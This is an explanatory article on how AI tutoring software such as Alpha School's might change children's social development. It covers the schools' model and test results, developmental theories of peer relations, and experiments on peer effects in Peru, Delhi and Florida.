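# What personalized AI tutoring could remove from children's social development

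## AI tutoring without classmates: what it is and where it is used

AI tutoring is teaching by software that adapts to each child. The child works at a screen while a program picks the exercises, marks the answers and raises the difficulty as the child masters the material. Schools have used simpler programs for decades, mostly for practice alongside ordinary lessons. In the 2020s, a few schools began teaching whole subjects with AI tutoring software, keeping adults in the room to encourage the children rather than teach them.

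In fully individualized AI tutoring, software teaches each child alone, at the child's own pace, in place of lessons shared with classmates. In a shared lesson, children hear one another's wrong answers, wait for a turn, help, argue, and sometimes torment each other. Children taught alone may miss social skills, habits and friendships they would have gained from classmates, but they may also escape disruption and bullying. No long trial has tested either possibility directly.

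### How the software teaches

The best-known example is Alpha School, a chain of American private schools that relies on software to teach academic subjects. In *The Alpha School Debate*, the education writer Wexler describes the basic process. An app first finds the student's starting level, which may be above or below their grade. It then sets lessons at that level, gives prompt feedback on answers, and offers harder work once the student has mastered the earlier material.

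Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025) gives a much more detailed account, written by a parent who moved three children to Austin, Texas, to try the school. Each child logged in to 8 to 12 required lessons a day and could take them in any order. A typical lesson was a short video followed by problems, mostly in off-the-shelf programs such as IXL, a commercial practice site. After a wrong answer, the child got an explanation and a small remedial lesson. A child who scored above 80% on a short test got credit for the lesson. After finishing all the lessons for a grade, the child took a longer test on the whole year's material before moving up. Old topics came back at intervals, timed for just before the child would forget them. A child who kept getting stuck had to book a video call with a remote coach, so people still did some of the teaching. The parent's daughter had such calls more than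 once a week.

"AI tutoring" is a loose term. The parent found no generative AI (the technology behind chatbots) in the children's platform in 2025 and called the platform a "turbocharged spreadsheet checklist with a spaced-repetition algorithm". Education Next's *AI Tutors* describes other, chat-based systems that can encourage and reassure students and respond to photos they upload. The difference probably matters for social development because, unlike a checklist, a patient, talkative program might take over part of what a child now seeks from a teacher or a friend.

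### Four arrangements

How much contact a child loses depends on how many shared lessons the software replaces. Four arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | What the software takes over | What the child still shares with classmates |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | An hour or so of practice or catch-up work a week | Nearly all lessons |
| Daily block | A fixed period each day, usually in one or two subjects | Most lessons and the rest of the school day |
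| All academic lessons at school | Every academic subject | Breaks, meals and whatever group activities the school runs |
| All lessons at home | Every academic subject, with no shared building | Online groups, outings and contact that the family arranges |

Alpha's software has been used in several of these. Community Impact's *Alpha School showcases expedited student learning through artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a company representative's statement that, as a supplement, the software had provided "intervention and enrichment" for 1,500 public-school students in more than 50 districts by September 2025. That averages fewer than 30 students per district, so it can have affected only a small part of school life in most of them.

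Larger public-school pilots followed, which are probably closest to the daily block. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports, from a *New York Times* review of company documents, that more than 2,600 public-school students in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform. Houston's school district, the largest in Texas, is trying it at two schools. Its superintendent, Mike Miles, told the *Times* that students spent more time on the apps than the district had planned, and that this cut into other activities. A school's timetable is therefore a poor guide to how many hours a child spends alone with the software.

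Alpha's private campuses teach all academic lessons through the software but keep the children in one building. Teaching at home separates children from classmates the most. Alpha sells a home platform, runs virtual campuses in Texas, and has an affiliated online charter school (publicly funded but independently run) in Arizona called Unbound Academy. The Astral Codex Ten parent saw early data from a trial of the home version, in which children worked about two hours a day and progressed at the ordinary rate, much slower than the company claimed for its campuses.

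### Alpha School's day

In CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours*, a 13-year-old at the new Chicago campus arrives at 8:45, greets his friends, and starts work on a laptop at 9. The company advertises two hours of academics, but the block takes up most of the morning. The Austin children started between 9:00 and 9:30 and finished between noon and 12:30, with a break every 20 to 30 minutes to run around outside. Students who miss their benchmarks work longer.

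The adults in the room, called "guides", get to know the students and motivate them, but do not plan lessons or grade homework (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Wealthy parents are buying their kids $75,000 AI schooling with guardrails*). The Austin schools had about one guide for every five children, a ratio few schools of any kind can afford. Students earn prizes and a school currency for making progress.

Afternoons are mostly for group workshops. At Alpha's campus for gifted students, younger children practised teamwork in escape rooms and formed a rock band, while older ones trained for debate and robotics competitions. At the main Austin school, a fifth-grade class bought and managed a small rental property. Another 45 minutes or so went to individual checklists, though these included tasks done in front of other people, such as giving visiting parents a tour.

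Alpha's in-person timetable individualizes only the academic lessons, which are followed by several hours of contact with others, some of it more cooperative than anything in a class where children copy from a board. Students no longer discuss academic subjects with each other, which Wexler thinks is a real loss. She argues that they should defend their ideas about a novel or a historical event in front of classmates, hear the opposite case and learn to disagree civilly, and she asks why a school would confine human interaction to "life skills". School size also matters. *AI driven education* (2025), a newspaper article on the chain, reports that some students have left after middle school because they wanted team sports, student council and a prom.

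### Growth, rejections and test results

Alpha is small but growing quickly. Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* reported 230 students nationwide at an earlier stage of the expansion. A spokesperson put the number above 1,200 in September 2026, and the *Times* counted about 1,500 in October, across roughly 50 campuses. Most campuses charge tuition of $40,000 to $75,000 a year.

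Public money has begun to reach schools that use AI tutoring through vouchers, which pay private tuition from state funds. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that Alpha had roughly quadrupled its Texas schools within a year, to more than 30 in-person and virtual campuses, and that the state had accepted most of them into its new voucher program. DeGuzman and Churchill (2026) reported in *Sports academy tied to Alpha School tops Texas voucher payouts* that by November, students at the Alpha-linked Texas Sports Academy had received $6.5 million, more than twice the sum for the next-largest recipient.

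Charter boards have been much harder to persuade. By March 2026 Alpha had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved it. Officials elsewhere doubted that two hours could cover the required subjects, worried about replacing certified teachers, and pointed out that the model's record came from families who could pay or had won scholarships. The Texas State Board of Education rejected Alpha 10 to 3 in 2025. Members cited the use of AI to teach, screen time and doubts about the company's test gains. *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool* (Churchill, 2026) cites official emails showing that the state's education commissioner was discussing the same tool for ordinary public schools three months after the vote. At least three Texas districts now use it.

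Other places are restricting screens and AI in schools instead. Los Angeles has banned screen time for younger students and limited it for older ones, and many districts and a growing number of states have also set limits, according to NPR's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026). New York City has announced a one-year ban on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade.

Academic results affect how much time students have for group activities. Alpha's free afternoons depend on two hours of software being enough to cover the curriculum. If students need longer, the software is likely to take time from group activities, as it did in Houston.

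Alpha's main measure is "2x growth" on MAP, an adaptive test that millions of American students take several times a year. *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* (Piper, 2026) explains that each student's expected gain is the median for students with the same grade and starting score. A third grader expected to gain 7 points who gains 14 has grown "2x". The ratio becomes meaningless when the expected gain is close to zero. A strong ninth-grade reader may be expected to gain only 0.23 points in a year, so a rise of 2 points, well within chance variation, counts as nearly 9x growth.

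Even on this measure, only 42% of students at the private campuses reached 2x in both mathematics and reading, according to internal data the *Times* reviewed. Among those who began at or below the national midpoint in mathematics, 37% reached 2x in that subject by winter. These figures contradict the advertising claim, but they do not show that the children learned little, because doubling a median gain is a high bar. Piper guesses that the program does produce real gains for children it suits, though the prizes for good scores make it hard to say how large those gains are.

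Tuition and admissions have less influence on the results at two charter schools. One, Texas Preparatory School in Austin, already faced closure over low scores and failed audits when it began using Alpha's software. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of the school's students were now passing state exams. The published pass rate was 21%, up from 19%, while the share of students performing at grade level fell from 10% to zero.

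In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, the mathematics educator Meyer compared first-year scores at Unbound Academy in Arizona with the school's own targets. In mathematics, 10% of students were proficient, against a target of 60% and a state average of 34%. In English, 28% were proficient, against a target of 65% and a state average of 42%. These scores are preliminary and come from a presentation to the school's board. Dao and Archer (2026) reported in *Arizona schools see small academic growth in spring 2026 assessment results* that the state released its official spring results in November.

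Meyer acknowledges that the students may have arrived further behind than the school expected. Unbound also differs from the private campuses in too many ways to isolate one cause of the low scores. Its students learn online, nobody selected them for "coachability", and its model allowed for about 20 students per guide. The scores could reflect a lack of classmates, too little contact with adults, students who were harder to teach, or the software itself.

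### The case for the model and the case against

Alpha's defenders first point to weaknesses in the schooling most children get now. Carl Hendrick, a senior learning scientist at the company, argues in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that teacher quality varies enormously, often more within a school than between schools, and that "you can't scale good teaching". A company can, however, improve software for every classroom at once. MacKenzie Price, who co-founded the school after her daughter grew bored in public school, stresses that no child has to wait for the class or keep up with it. In *AI-focused private school expands* (2025), Alpha's parent company, 2 Hour Learning, promises that the hours saved will go to life skills, passion projects and other activities in the afternoon, so on this view the software leaves more time for socializing.

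The most common objection is that Alpha selects its students. Its private campuses can turn children away, and Meyer found that applicants must spend a trial day at the school, have no expulsions or suspensions, and be willing to "uplift one another". Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped develop the MAP system, told Scientific American that strong scores may reflect who attends rather than what the school does. Children who were already sociable and well behaved when they arrived would also make the school's social life look good, regardless of the software's effect on them.

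Piper thinks many parents know that the growth figures are inflated and choose Alpha anyway, partly for a rich, ambitious, tech-savvy set of peers. If she is right, some of the families who pay most for individual teaching are also paying for their children to be around those peers.

Other critics say that test scores leave out much of what school is for. Gerald LeTendre, who studies education policy at Pennsylvania State University, sees no evidence that AI tutoring alone can reproduce "all of the multiple effects that one gets from studying in a classroom". An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues that dashboards do not measure belonging or resilience, and that an adult can be present while a child works without taking part. Riley (2026), in *The future of education isn’t here*, complains that students race through the software to earn points they can spend. Former staff and some parents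 have also told reporters about faulty lessons, late-night work and anxiety, though Alpha disputes much of that reporting. None of these critics has measured the social development of Alpha's students, and the company has not published any such measurements.

### Terms, and the question itself

A *peer effect* is a change in a student's outcomes caused by the traits or behaviour of other students. For example, a boy may start borrowing library books because the girl beside him always has one, or a class may lose ten minutes of every lesson to one child's outbursts. *Non-cognitive skills* are traits and abilities that achievement tests do not score, such as cooperation, self-control and persistence. A child uses these skills when she loses a board game and sets up the pieces for another round.

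Studies usually measure effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a unit based on how widely scores spread. Among 100 children ranked by score, a gain of 0.1 SD moves the child in the middle past about four others, from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

*Displacement* is the loss of contact with other children because they spend the time using a machine instead. For example, if two friends used to work through fractions together and now do them on separate tablets with headphones on, the software has displaced their conversation. It would have displaced very little if they had previously filled in worksheets in silence.

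That last example shows why "is AI tutoring bad for children's social development?" has no single answer. The effect depends largely on the classroom that the software replaces. Children have more to lose from leaving a class that debates and builds things together than one that sits in rows and listens, and a child who is bullied every day may be better off leaving. It also depends on the child, because one with siblings, neighbours and a football team can spare some contact at school, while for another, school may be the only place to meet anyone of the same age. The amount of time matters too, since software might replace an hour a week or every lesson for nine years. A usable question is how a particular kind of child's social skills, friendships and sense of belonging (feeling accepted and valued by others at school) would change if software took over a stated number of hours from a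 stated kind of classroom.

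## Why developmental theories give other children a role of their own

An adult usually knows more than a child and can overrule the child when they disagree, while two nine-year-olds have to settle a disagreement some other way. In *Peer Relations as a Developmental Context*, Bukowski, Buhrmester and Underwood (2011) call children's relations with adults "vertical" and their relations with other children "horizontal", and argue that horizontal relations offer far more practice in negotiating as equals. Several well-known theories build on this distinction but differ on what children gain from one another, and therefore on what a child taught alone by software would miss.

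### Rules, friends and groups

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Piaget questioned children about lies, punishments, sharing and the rules of marbles. He concluded that children have two moralities. The first comes from adults. Small children respect their parents and treat their commands as fixed facts, so they think whatever an adult prescribes is fair. The second comes from cooperation between equals. To keep a game going when neither player can command the other, each has to work out what the other wants and weigh it against their own wishes. Children gradually come to treat rules as agreements they owe it to each other to keep.

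Piaget gave rough ages for this change. Until 7 or 8, children put obedience above fairness. From about 8 to 11, they insist on strict equality, and from 11 or 12 they start to allow for circumstances, for example by favouring a younger player. Six- and seven-year-olds told him that hitting back was naughty, though they did it all the time. Ten-year-olds thought it was fair, but one boy of ten preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget believed that a sense of justice needs "a long reciprocal education of the children by each other". His interviews are better evidence for the ages than for this cause, because ten-year-olds differ from six-year-olds in many ways besides having played more with equals.

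The American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, whose theory appeared in 1953, focused more on friendship than on rules. According to the online summary *Harry Stack Sullivan*, he thought that children of about 4 to 8 learn to compete, cooperate and compromise with playmates. Between about 8 and 13, they look for a "chum", a best friend of the same sex. Bukowski and colleagues explain that, for Sullivan, being liked by an equal shows children that they are acceptable as they are, and can even undo damage from a bad home. In his theory, children whom the group excludes at this age go on feeling inferior. Sullivan's own childhood fits the theory only partly. He was an isolated boy with one close friend, but McGraw Hill's outline of his life notes that the friend was five years older.

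Harris (1995), in *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, shifted attention from pairs to groups. Harris argued that, across the ordinary range of families, parents' behaviour has no lasting effect on adult personality, a claim that other psychologists dispute. In Harris's view, children learn how to act outside the home by seeing themselves as members of a group, such as fourth-grade girls, and adopting its norms. A child learns from a friend how to behave with that friend, whereas children in a group "learn how to behave in public".

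Language is Harris's best example. The children of immigrants pick up their peers' language and often stop wanting to speak their parents' language, even at home. In Hawaii between 1900 and 1920, the children of plantation workers from many countries turned their parents' makeshift pidgin into a complete new language, and children of the same age spoke it alike. Personality is harder to explain this way. Harris cites a Swedish study that followed children from 18 months to 16 years. Shy boys became less shy after age six, but shy girls did not. Harris thinks boys tease a timid boy until he masters his fear, but the researchers did not say who was responsible for the change. In Edge's *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, Harris admitted that the theory of personality was "still largely untested", and later told Scientific American that it was incomplete, though good at explaining socialization.

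### Children unlike oneself

Groups also divide children. Harris describes an experiment at a summer camp called Robbers Cave, where researchers randomly split 11-year-old boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. Merely hearing the other group at play some way off was enough to make the Rattlers want to drive it away. The Eagles gave up swearing because the Rattlers swore.

In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport named four conditions under which contact between groups makes people less prejudiced: the groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of the authorities. In a passage quoted in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*, he adds that the contact should lead people to see their "common interests and common humanity". FORRT's open textbook *Intergroup Contact Theory* points out that he never claimed contact always works.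 Casual, unstructured contact can make prejudice worse, according to Simply Psychology's *Intergroup Contact Hypothesis*.

A teacher can create all four conditions by putting a newly arrived immigrant and a local child on the same project. Children left to themselves often separate into groups. Harris notes that girls and boys sit at separate tables in the lunchroom, and that children in racially mixed schools may also split by race. A school that moves lessons to software but keeps lunch and breaks may therefore be keeping the hours when children mix least.

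Allport's idea is difficult to test because prejudiced people avoid contact with other groups. Pettigrew reviewed the research in *Intergroup Contact Theory* and judged that the effect of friendship across groups is too large for this avoidance to explain. He also found that writers had added conditions to the theory that help but are not essential. Experiments on mixing rich and poor students, covered in the next section, avoid much of the selection problem because the students did not choose their classmates.

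### A quarrel over a cardboard bridge

Suppose Maya and Ben, both nine, have to use one sheet of cardboard to build a bridge that will hold a dictionary. Ben wants an arch and Maya wants a flat deck on towers, so each has to explain a plan to someone who prefers a different one. Ben calls Maya's plan stupid. Somebody at the table laughs, and Maya folds her arms and stops working.

Ben cannot hold the pieces and tape them at the same time, so he needs her back. He mumbles an apology, which she ignores, and then makes a better one. They put his arch under her deck and agree that next time nobody cuts anything until both have drawn their plans.

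Piaget would emphasize that Maya and Ben made the new rule themselves, without an adult. Sullivan would consider whether they were friends, because then Ben would want Maya's goodwill as well as her help. Harris would look at the other children at the table, since the laugh showed everyone what the group tolerates. If Maya and Ben came from groups that seldom mix, Allport would credit the teacher for having them build one bridge together.

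The quarrel could also have gone badly. Ben might never have apologized, or a stronger child might have grabbed the cardboard. Piaget's account depends on equality between children, and a bully who gives orders is more like the commanding adult in that account than the cooperating playmate. A child bullied by classmates may get very little of the practice these theories describe.

Now suppose that Maya builds the bridge alone with a patient AI tutor.

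| Step | With Ben | With the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Ben wants a different bridge and gives his reasons | The tutor can warn that the deck will sag, but does not want a bridge of its own |
| Hurt | Either child can hurt the other | Maya may feel frustrated, but she cannot wrong the tutor |
| Repair | Ben has to regain Maya's goodwill before they can go on | There is nothing to repair, and Maya can go on whenever she likes |
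| Compromise | Each gives up part of a plan | Maya improves her plan or keeps it, with nobody else's wishes to consider |

Part of the disagreement remains, because Maya still has to defend or change her design, but repair and compromise disappear. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) similarly observe that a conversational program can listen, praise and disagree, but has no needs of its own and no feelings to hurt.

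Maya also loses the experience of being needed, because a tutor can support her without needing her help. *Feeling Needed and Useful during the Transition to Young Adulthood* (Fuligni, Smola and Al Salek, 2025) surveyed two samples of 237 and 298 people aged 18 to 25. Those who felt needed and useful to family and friends reported better psychological well-being, even when the analysis controlled for how much support they received. This is a correlation among young adults, so it is only weak evidence about nine-year-olds.

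A company could program a tutor to sulk until the child apologized. Some young children would probably take the sulking seriously, and might apologize and mean it. Grindal notes in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) that preschoolers readily attribute feelings to objects with faces. The Hechinger Report describes a boy who clutched his companion robot, Moxie, when its maker shut down, crying "I don't want Moxie to die!" An older child who knew that the machine felt nothing would only be practising the words of an apology.

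### What the theories predict at each age

The predictions below apply to children when software replaces their cooperative lessons and they get no extra contact with other children to make up for it. Allport gave no ages. The last row relies on Harris's observation that teenagers sort themselves by interests, ethnicity and social class. This sorting makes lessons with assigned partners more important for mixing.

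| Age | Theory | Expected difference from children in shared lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Sullivan | More trouble taking turns and compromising in games |
| 8 to 12 | Piaget | Longer reliance on adults to settle disputes, and a later start in allowing for circumstances |
| 8 to 13 | Sullivan | Fewer close friendships and stronger feelings of inferiority, except among children who keep one good friend |
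| 6 to 16 | Harris | Less change toward the norms of other children, with shy boys staying shy |
| All school ages, most in the teens | Allport | Less ease with other groups, but only if the lost lessons were mixed and cooperative |

Two kinds of children would help to test Sullivan's theory against Harris's. The first has a best friend next door but belongs to no group. Sullivan's theory predicts that this child will do well, while Harris's predicts that the child will not learn how to behave in public. The second trains with a football team four days a week but has no close friend. Sullivan's theory predicts that this child will do badly, while Harris's predicts that the child will learn how to behave in public.

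### Whether children could learn this elsewhere

None of these theories requires a school. Harris writes that children form play groups in every society, and that in small villages these include siblings and cousins of many ages. Large groups of unrelated children born in the same year are a product of schooling. Bukowski and colleagues list playgrounds, summer camps and sports teams among the settings where children meet. Children could spend time in these settings during the afternoons that AI tutoring is supposed to free.

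Siblings are a less certain substitute. They quarrel and reconcile constantly, but according to Harris, how children get on with siblings has little or no connection with how they get on with peers. Only children also grow up with much the same personalities as people with siblings. Perhaps sibling quarrels teach little useful outside the home, or perhaps only children learn at school what they miss at home. Most of the people in those studies had classmates, so the results don't show whether siblings would be enough for a child without classmates. Home-educated children, discussed in a later section, provide a closer test.

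Adults may matter more than the theories first suggest. Piaget wrote that an adult who treats a child as an equal and teaches by example has an enormous influence. According to *The Juvenile*, a psychoanalytic text, Sullivan thought that an important adult outside the family could rescue a child from a harmful home, just as a chum could. Software that takes over instruction might free adults to form relationships like these. Alpha's Austin schools have enough guides to try this.

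Harris's evidence points the other way. Six Jewish children spent their first three years together in a Nazi concentration camp, looked after by a changing series of adults, none of whom survived. When the children reached England, they were indifferent or hostile to adults and cared only about each other, yet they reportedly grew into normal adults. Children who grew up without either parents or peers did much worse. These few extreme cases cannot show what happens when a child with a loving family loses four hours of shared lessons. In a later paper, *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, Harris argued that each person who influences a child does so only in their own domain. If so, even an excellent guide could not teach a child to get on with other children.

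AI might also help some children make friends. Grindal, who is otherwise worried about AI companions, reports that teenagers use them to rehearse awkward conversations and practise resolving conflicts. This could be valuable for a shy child. Harris observes that social failure tends to bring more failure, so a child who can get an apology wrong in private might avoid a humiliation that would follow them for years. But the practice may not carry over to real life. Harris cites an experiment in which six-month-old babies learned to move a mobile by kicking, then seemed not to recognize it a day later because the playpen had a different liner. Older children transfer what they learn far better than babies do, but going from an AI to a classmate who might laugh at their apology is also a bigger change.

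### What remains unknown, and what would settle it

Researchers who spoke about children and AI in 2026 differ in how sure they are. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, told The Hechinger Report that AI use "will not lead to the ability to deeply connect with other people". Her argument is mostly about the first years of life and companion toys, which she calls too "deferential". It applies less well to a mathematics program that tells a ten-year-old when an answer is wrong.

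Shah and Murphy-Reuter are more cautious, writing that researchers still lack evidence on how children interpret their exchanges with AI, how these compare with human relationships, and how they shape a child's idea of friendship and trust. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, where Murphy-Reuter works, reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 5% examined how AI affects how people form relationships and attachments.

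An experiment could test the competing views. Schools would record how much time each child already spends with siblings, neighbours and in clubs, then randomly choose which children have their shared lessons replaced by software. A year later, researchers would pair each child with a stranger of the same age, ask the two to build a bridge from a single sheet of cardboard, and film what happens when they disagree about the design.

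If other settings can replace classmates, only children with little outside contact should have become worse at compromising and making up after arguments. If classmates supply something that clubs and siblings do not, children with plenty of outside contact should have become worse too. If adults matter more than classmates, clubs or siblings, the results should depend mainly on how close each child is to parents and guides. To test whether rehearsal helps, researchers could give a random half of the shy children several weeks of practice with an AI, then see whether they cope better than the other half when a stranger says something the AI never did.

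## Experiments that change who a child's classmates are

If Harris is right that children adopt the norms of their group, a child should turn out somewhat differently in a different class. Economists have tested this by comparing students who ended up with different classmates by chance or because of a rule change. They have found effects on social skills, generosity, work habits and even adult earnings. Most of the effects are small, and several are harmful.

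### Why similar friends prove little

Suppose two best friends, Ana and Lucía, both stay behind on Fridays to tidy the school library. One may have made the other more helpful, they may have become friends because both were already helpful, or they may share a teacher who praises volunteers.

Even if Ana and Lucía do influence each other, they do it at the same time, so a researcher who sees only that they are alike cannot tell how much influence went in each direction. The economist Charles Manski described this difficulty in 1993, and economists call it the reflection problem because a person and their mirror image also move together. *The Long-Run Effects of Disruptive Peers* (Carrell, Hoekstra and Kuka, 2016) names reflection and students choosing similar company as the two main threats to research on peer effects.

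Random assignment prevents children from choosing whom they work with, so helpful children are no more likely than others to get helpful partners. The partners still share a teacher and influence each other, so researchers also measure each student's traits before the group first meets, when neither the partners nor a new teacher could have affected them. When researchers cannot assign children randomly, they can look for something about a child that classmates could hardly have caused, such as violence at home.

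Assigning students to groups at random tends to produce groups that are much alike. An experimenter studying how very sociable peers affect a shy student may therefore have almost no very sociable groups to study. One solution is to plan some groups that differ sharply and use a lottery only to decide who joins which group.

### Sociable neighbours in Peruvian dormitories

*Social and Cognitive Peer Effects* (Zárate, 2018) describes an experiment at Peru's public boarding schools, which teach talented students from low-income families for the last three years of secondary school. Zárate surveyed students about their friends and study partners to find the most central students in each school's social network, meaning those with ties to many well-connected people. A lottery then gave some students beds near central students and others beds near less central ones. The lottery separately varied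 whether a student's neighbours had high or low scores on the admission tests.

Being neighbours in a dormitory made two students 18 percentage points more likely to socialize with each other. To measure social skills, Zárate combined psychological tests with counts of how many other students saw someone as a leader, or as popular, friendly or shy. These counts help because people are poor judges of their own social skills.

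Having more sociable neighbours raised social skills by 0.067 SD across boys and girls, which would move a student in the middle past fewer than three others in a hundred. Most of the gain went to students who were less sociable at the start. For them, a one-SD rise in their roommates' sociability improved social skills by 0.237 SD, enough to move a student in the middle past about nine in a hundred. The published version, *Uncovering Peer Effects in Social and Academic Skills* (Zárate, 2023), reports that socially central neighbours improved boys' social skills.

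Harris believed the Swedish boys outgrew their shyness because they were teased, but the Peruvian results suggest a kinder explanation. When less sociable students had sociable roommates, they did not interact with their roommates more, but they were happier with their dormitory and found the people in it more empathetic. Zárate's explanation is that a shy boy who starts a conversation with someone friendly is more likely to succeed, which makes him more confident about trying again with other people.

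Higher-achieving neighbours did not help in the same way. Among lower-achieving students, a one-SD rise in their roommates' academic scores reduced scores by 0.082 SD in mathematics and 0.122 SD in reading. The published version reports a decrease in girls' test scores. Zárate again points to confidence. A struggling student surrounded by excellent ones may decide she is not good at the subject and work less at it.

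These teenagers slept, ate and studied in the same place, so they had far more contact than classmates at a day school. The schools had also chosen them partly on how well they got on with others during observed tasks, which probably kept out some of the most withdrawn applicants. A quiet nine-year-old at an ordinary school could gain less from sociable classmates, because they spend less time together, or more, because the child has more room to improve.

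### Study groups at university

In *Peers Affect Personality Development*, Shan and Zölitz (2023) studied the personality, rather than the social skills, of university students aged 18 to 22. Over five years, 963 students in an introductory economics course signed up for study groups, and a lottery put them in groups of four. Each group received its members' phone numbers and a $20 voucher for drinks at the university bar. They could then meet as often as they liked.

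The students answered a personality questionnaire before they knew their groups and again just before the final exam. Those whose partners had started one SD more conscientious became 0.046 to 0.060 SD more conscientious themselves. The effect was about 0.055 SD for competitiveness and 0.065 SD for openness to new experiences. In follow-up surveys one to four years later, the effects on conscientiousness and competitiveness were still visible, but the effect on openness seemed to have faded.

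Partners' extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism had no detectable effect. Shan and Zölitz point out that the traits that spread also predict academic success, and suggest that students copy what is useful at university. Exam results fit this explanation, since having partners one SD more conscientious raised a student's score by 0.052 SD, about as much as having partners one SD better at mathematics.

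The results are less encouraging for children's social development than the paper's title suggests. Agreeableness and extraversion, the traits closest to getting on with people, did not spread. Young adults may also differ from children. Shan and Zölitz cite a 2021 study by Bietenbeck of American primary school classes, in which motivated classmates improved children's reading scores but did not make the children significantly more motivated. The university experiment does show that a few months of voluntary meetings can change, for years, how people describe their own work habits. If something similar happens at age ten, a child working alone would miss the examples set by both diligent and lazy classmates.

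### Rich and poor children in Delhi

In 2007, after pressure from the city's High Court, the government of Delhi ordered 395 private schools to reserve 20% of their places for children from households earning less than 100,000 rupees a year, about $2,000. The schools could not charge these children fees or teach them in separate classes. In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, Rao (2018) used the order to study how poor classmates affect rich children. Rao compares the income gap between the two groups to that between American families earning $23,000 and $200,000 a year sending their children to the same school.

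The order applied only to new entrants. In most elite schools, children who started in 2007 or later had poor classmates, while the year groups above them had none. Older and younger children differ in other ways too, so Rao also used a few elite schools that were exempt, usually because of who owned their land, and two that complied a year late. If poor classmates make rich children more generous, the younger children should be unusually generous only in the schools and year groups where the order applied. This natural experiment did not assign classmates at random, so it assumes that, without the order, the difference between younger and older children would have been the same in every type of school.

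Rao collected data on 2,362 students in grades 2 to 5 at 17 schools, mostly by watching what they did when being kind or fair meant giving something up. School records showed who spent two weekend afternoons making greeting cards for a charity. In a sharing game, each child received 10 rupees and could give any part of it to an unknown child at another school. For a relay race, children watched pairs of runners sprint and then chose one as a teammate, knowing they would later have to spend two hours playing with that child. The fast runners were mostly poor. Finally, Rao asked how much money each child would want for attending a weekend play date at a school for poor children.

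In the relay, children from the school without poor students often accepted a lower chance of winning to avoid a poor teammate. When the prize was 50 rupees, they chose a slower rich runner over a faster poor one 35% of the time. At 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the oldest children, this fell to 5%. Children who had poor classmates discriminated less at every prize level. Only two private schools took part in the relay, and Rao advises caution about the precision of this result.

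Some of the changes had nothing to do with poverty. Rich children with poor classmates also gave 24% more to other rich children, and were more likely to choose 5 rupees each for themselves and a schoolmate over 6 for themselves and 1 for the schoolmate. Their poor classmates gave away less than they did, so the rich children were not simply copying them. Allport's theory predicts less prejudice against the poor, but not this broader preference for equal shares, which is closer to what Piaget expected children to learn from dealing with equals.

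A class with poor students may also differ in other ways, such as teachers talking more about inequality. To separate such differences from the effect of children working together, Rao used the way some schools assigned study groups. Students spent about an hour a day in groups of two to four, working on tasks such as craft projects and mathematics problems. Ten of the 17 schools formed these groups alphabetically by first name. In those schools, a rich child whose name was next to a poor child's on the class list had about a 90% chance of having a poor study partner, compared with 40% for other rich children. In the remaining schools, being next to a poor child on the list affected neither the groups nor the children's behaviour, so the names were not the cause.

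| Outcome for rich children | Effect of having poor classmates | Effect of having a poor study partner |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering for the charity | Up 13 percentage points, from 24% | Up 15 points |
| Share of the 10 rupees given to a poor child | Up 12 points | Up 11 points |
| Choosing a slower rich teammate over a faster poor one | Down 12 points | Down 15 points |
| Payment wanted for the play date | Down 19% | Down 24% |

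The two columns overlap, because a child with a poor study partner also has poor classmates. The estimates for study partners are less precise, and those for volunteering and the relay could plausibly be due to chance. Even so, the pattern is consistent. Rao calculates that having a poor study partner accounts by itself for 70% of the increase in willingness to play with poor children and 38% of the increase in generosity towards them. Both figures are probably too low, since the children also met outside their study groups.

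The rich children's English scores fell slightly, but their Hindi and mathematics scores did not. Teachers reported more swearing but no more violence or disruption. The study's design could not show how the poor children fared. Other experiments support the main result. Rao cites a review by Paluck and colleagues of 27 studies that randomly arranged contact with a minority group. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations.

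If a school replaced all its shared lessons with software, that daily hour in small groups would be among the first things to go. Lunch and breaks might not make up for it, because the rich and poor children in Delhi were grouped by the class list rather than by choice, and they had mathematics problems to solve together.

### Disruptive classmates

In a shared lesson, one child's outburst can stop the teaching for everyone. The economist Edward Lazear modeled this in 2001. If each of 25 children behaves well 98% of the time, and their interruptions are independent, the lesson runs uninterrupted only about 60% of the time. Adding one child who interrupts often lowers that figure sharply.

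Carrell, Hoekstra and Kuka followed children who attended primary school in Alachua County, Florida, between 1995 and 2003. They checked about 20,000 children against court records of petitions for protection from a violent family member. Just under 5% of the children came from families with such a petition. Earlier research had found that these children, especially the boys, disrupted their classmates' learning and behaviour. The three researchers call them "disruptive peers", though many were victims themselves.

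Carrell and colleagues compared year groups within the same school, because families choose schools and comparing different schools would mislead. One year's intake may happen to include several children from violent homes and the next year's very few. The number of such children in a year group was unrelated to the group's size or, with rare exceptions, to the other students' race, sex and family income, as expected if the number varied by chance.

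The effects lasted into adulthood. In the final version of the paper, Carrell, Hoekstra and Kuka (2018) report that having one disruptive classmate in a class of 25 throughout primary school reduced earnings at ages 24 to 28 by 3%. They estimate that one year with such a classmate costs the rest of the class $80,000 in future earnings, in today's value, or about $3,300 for each of the other 24 children.

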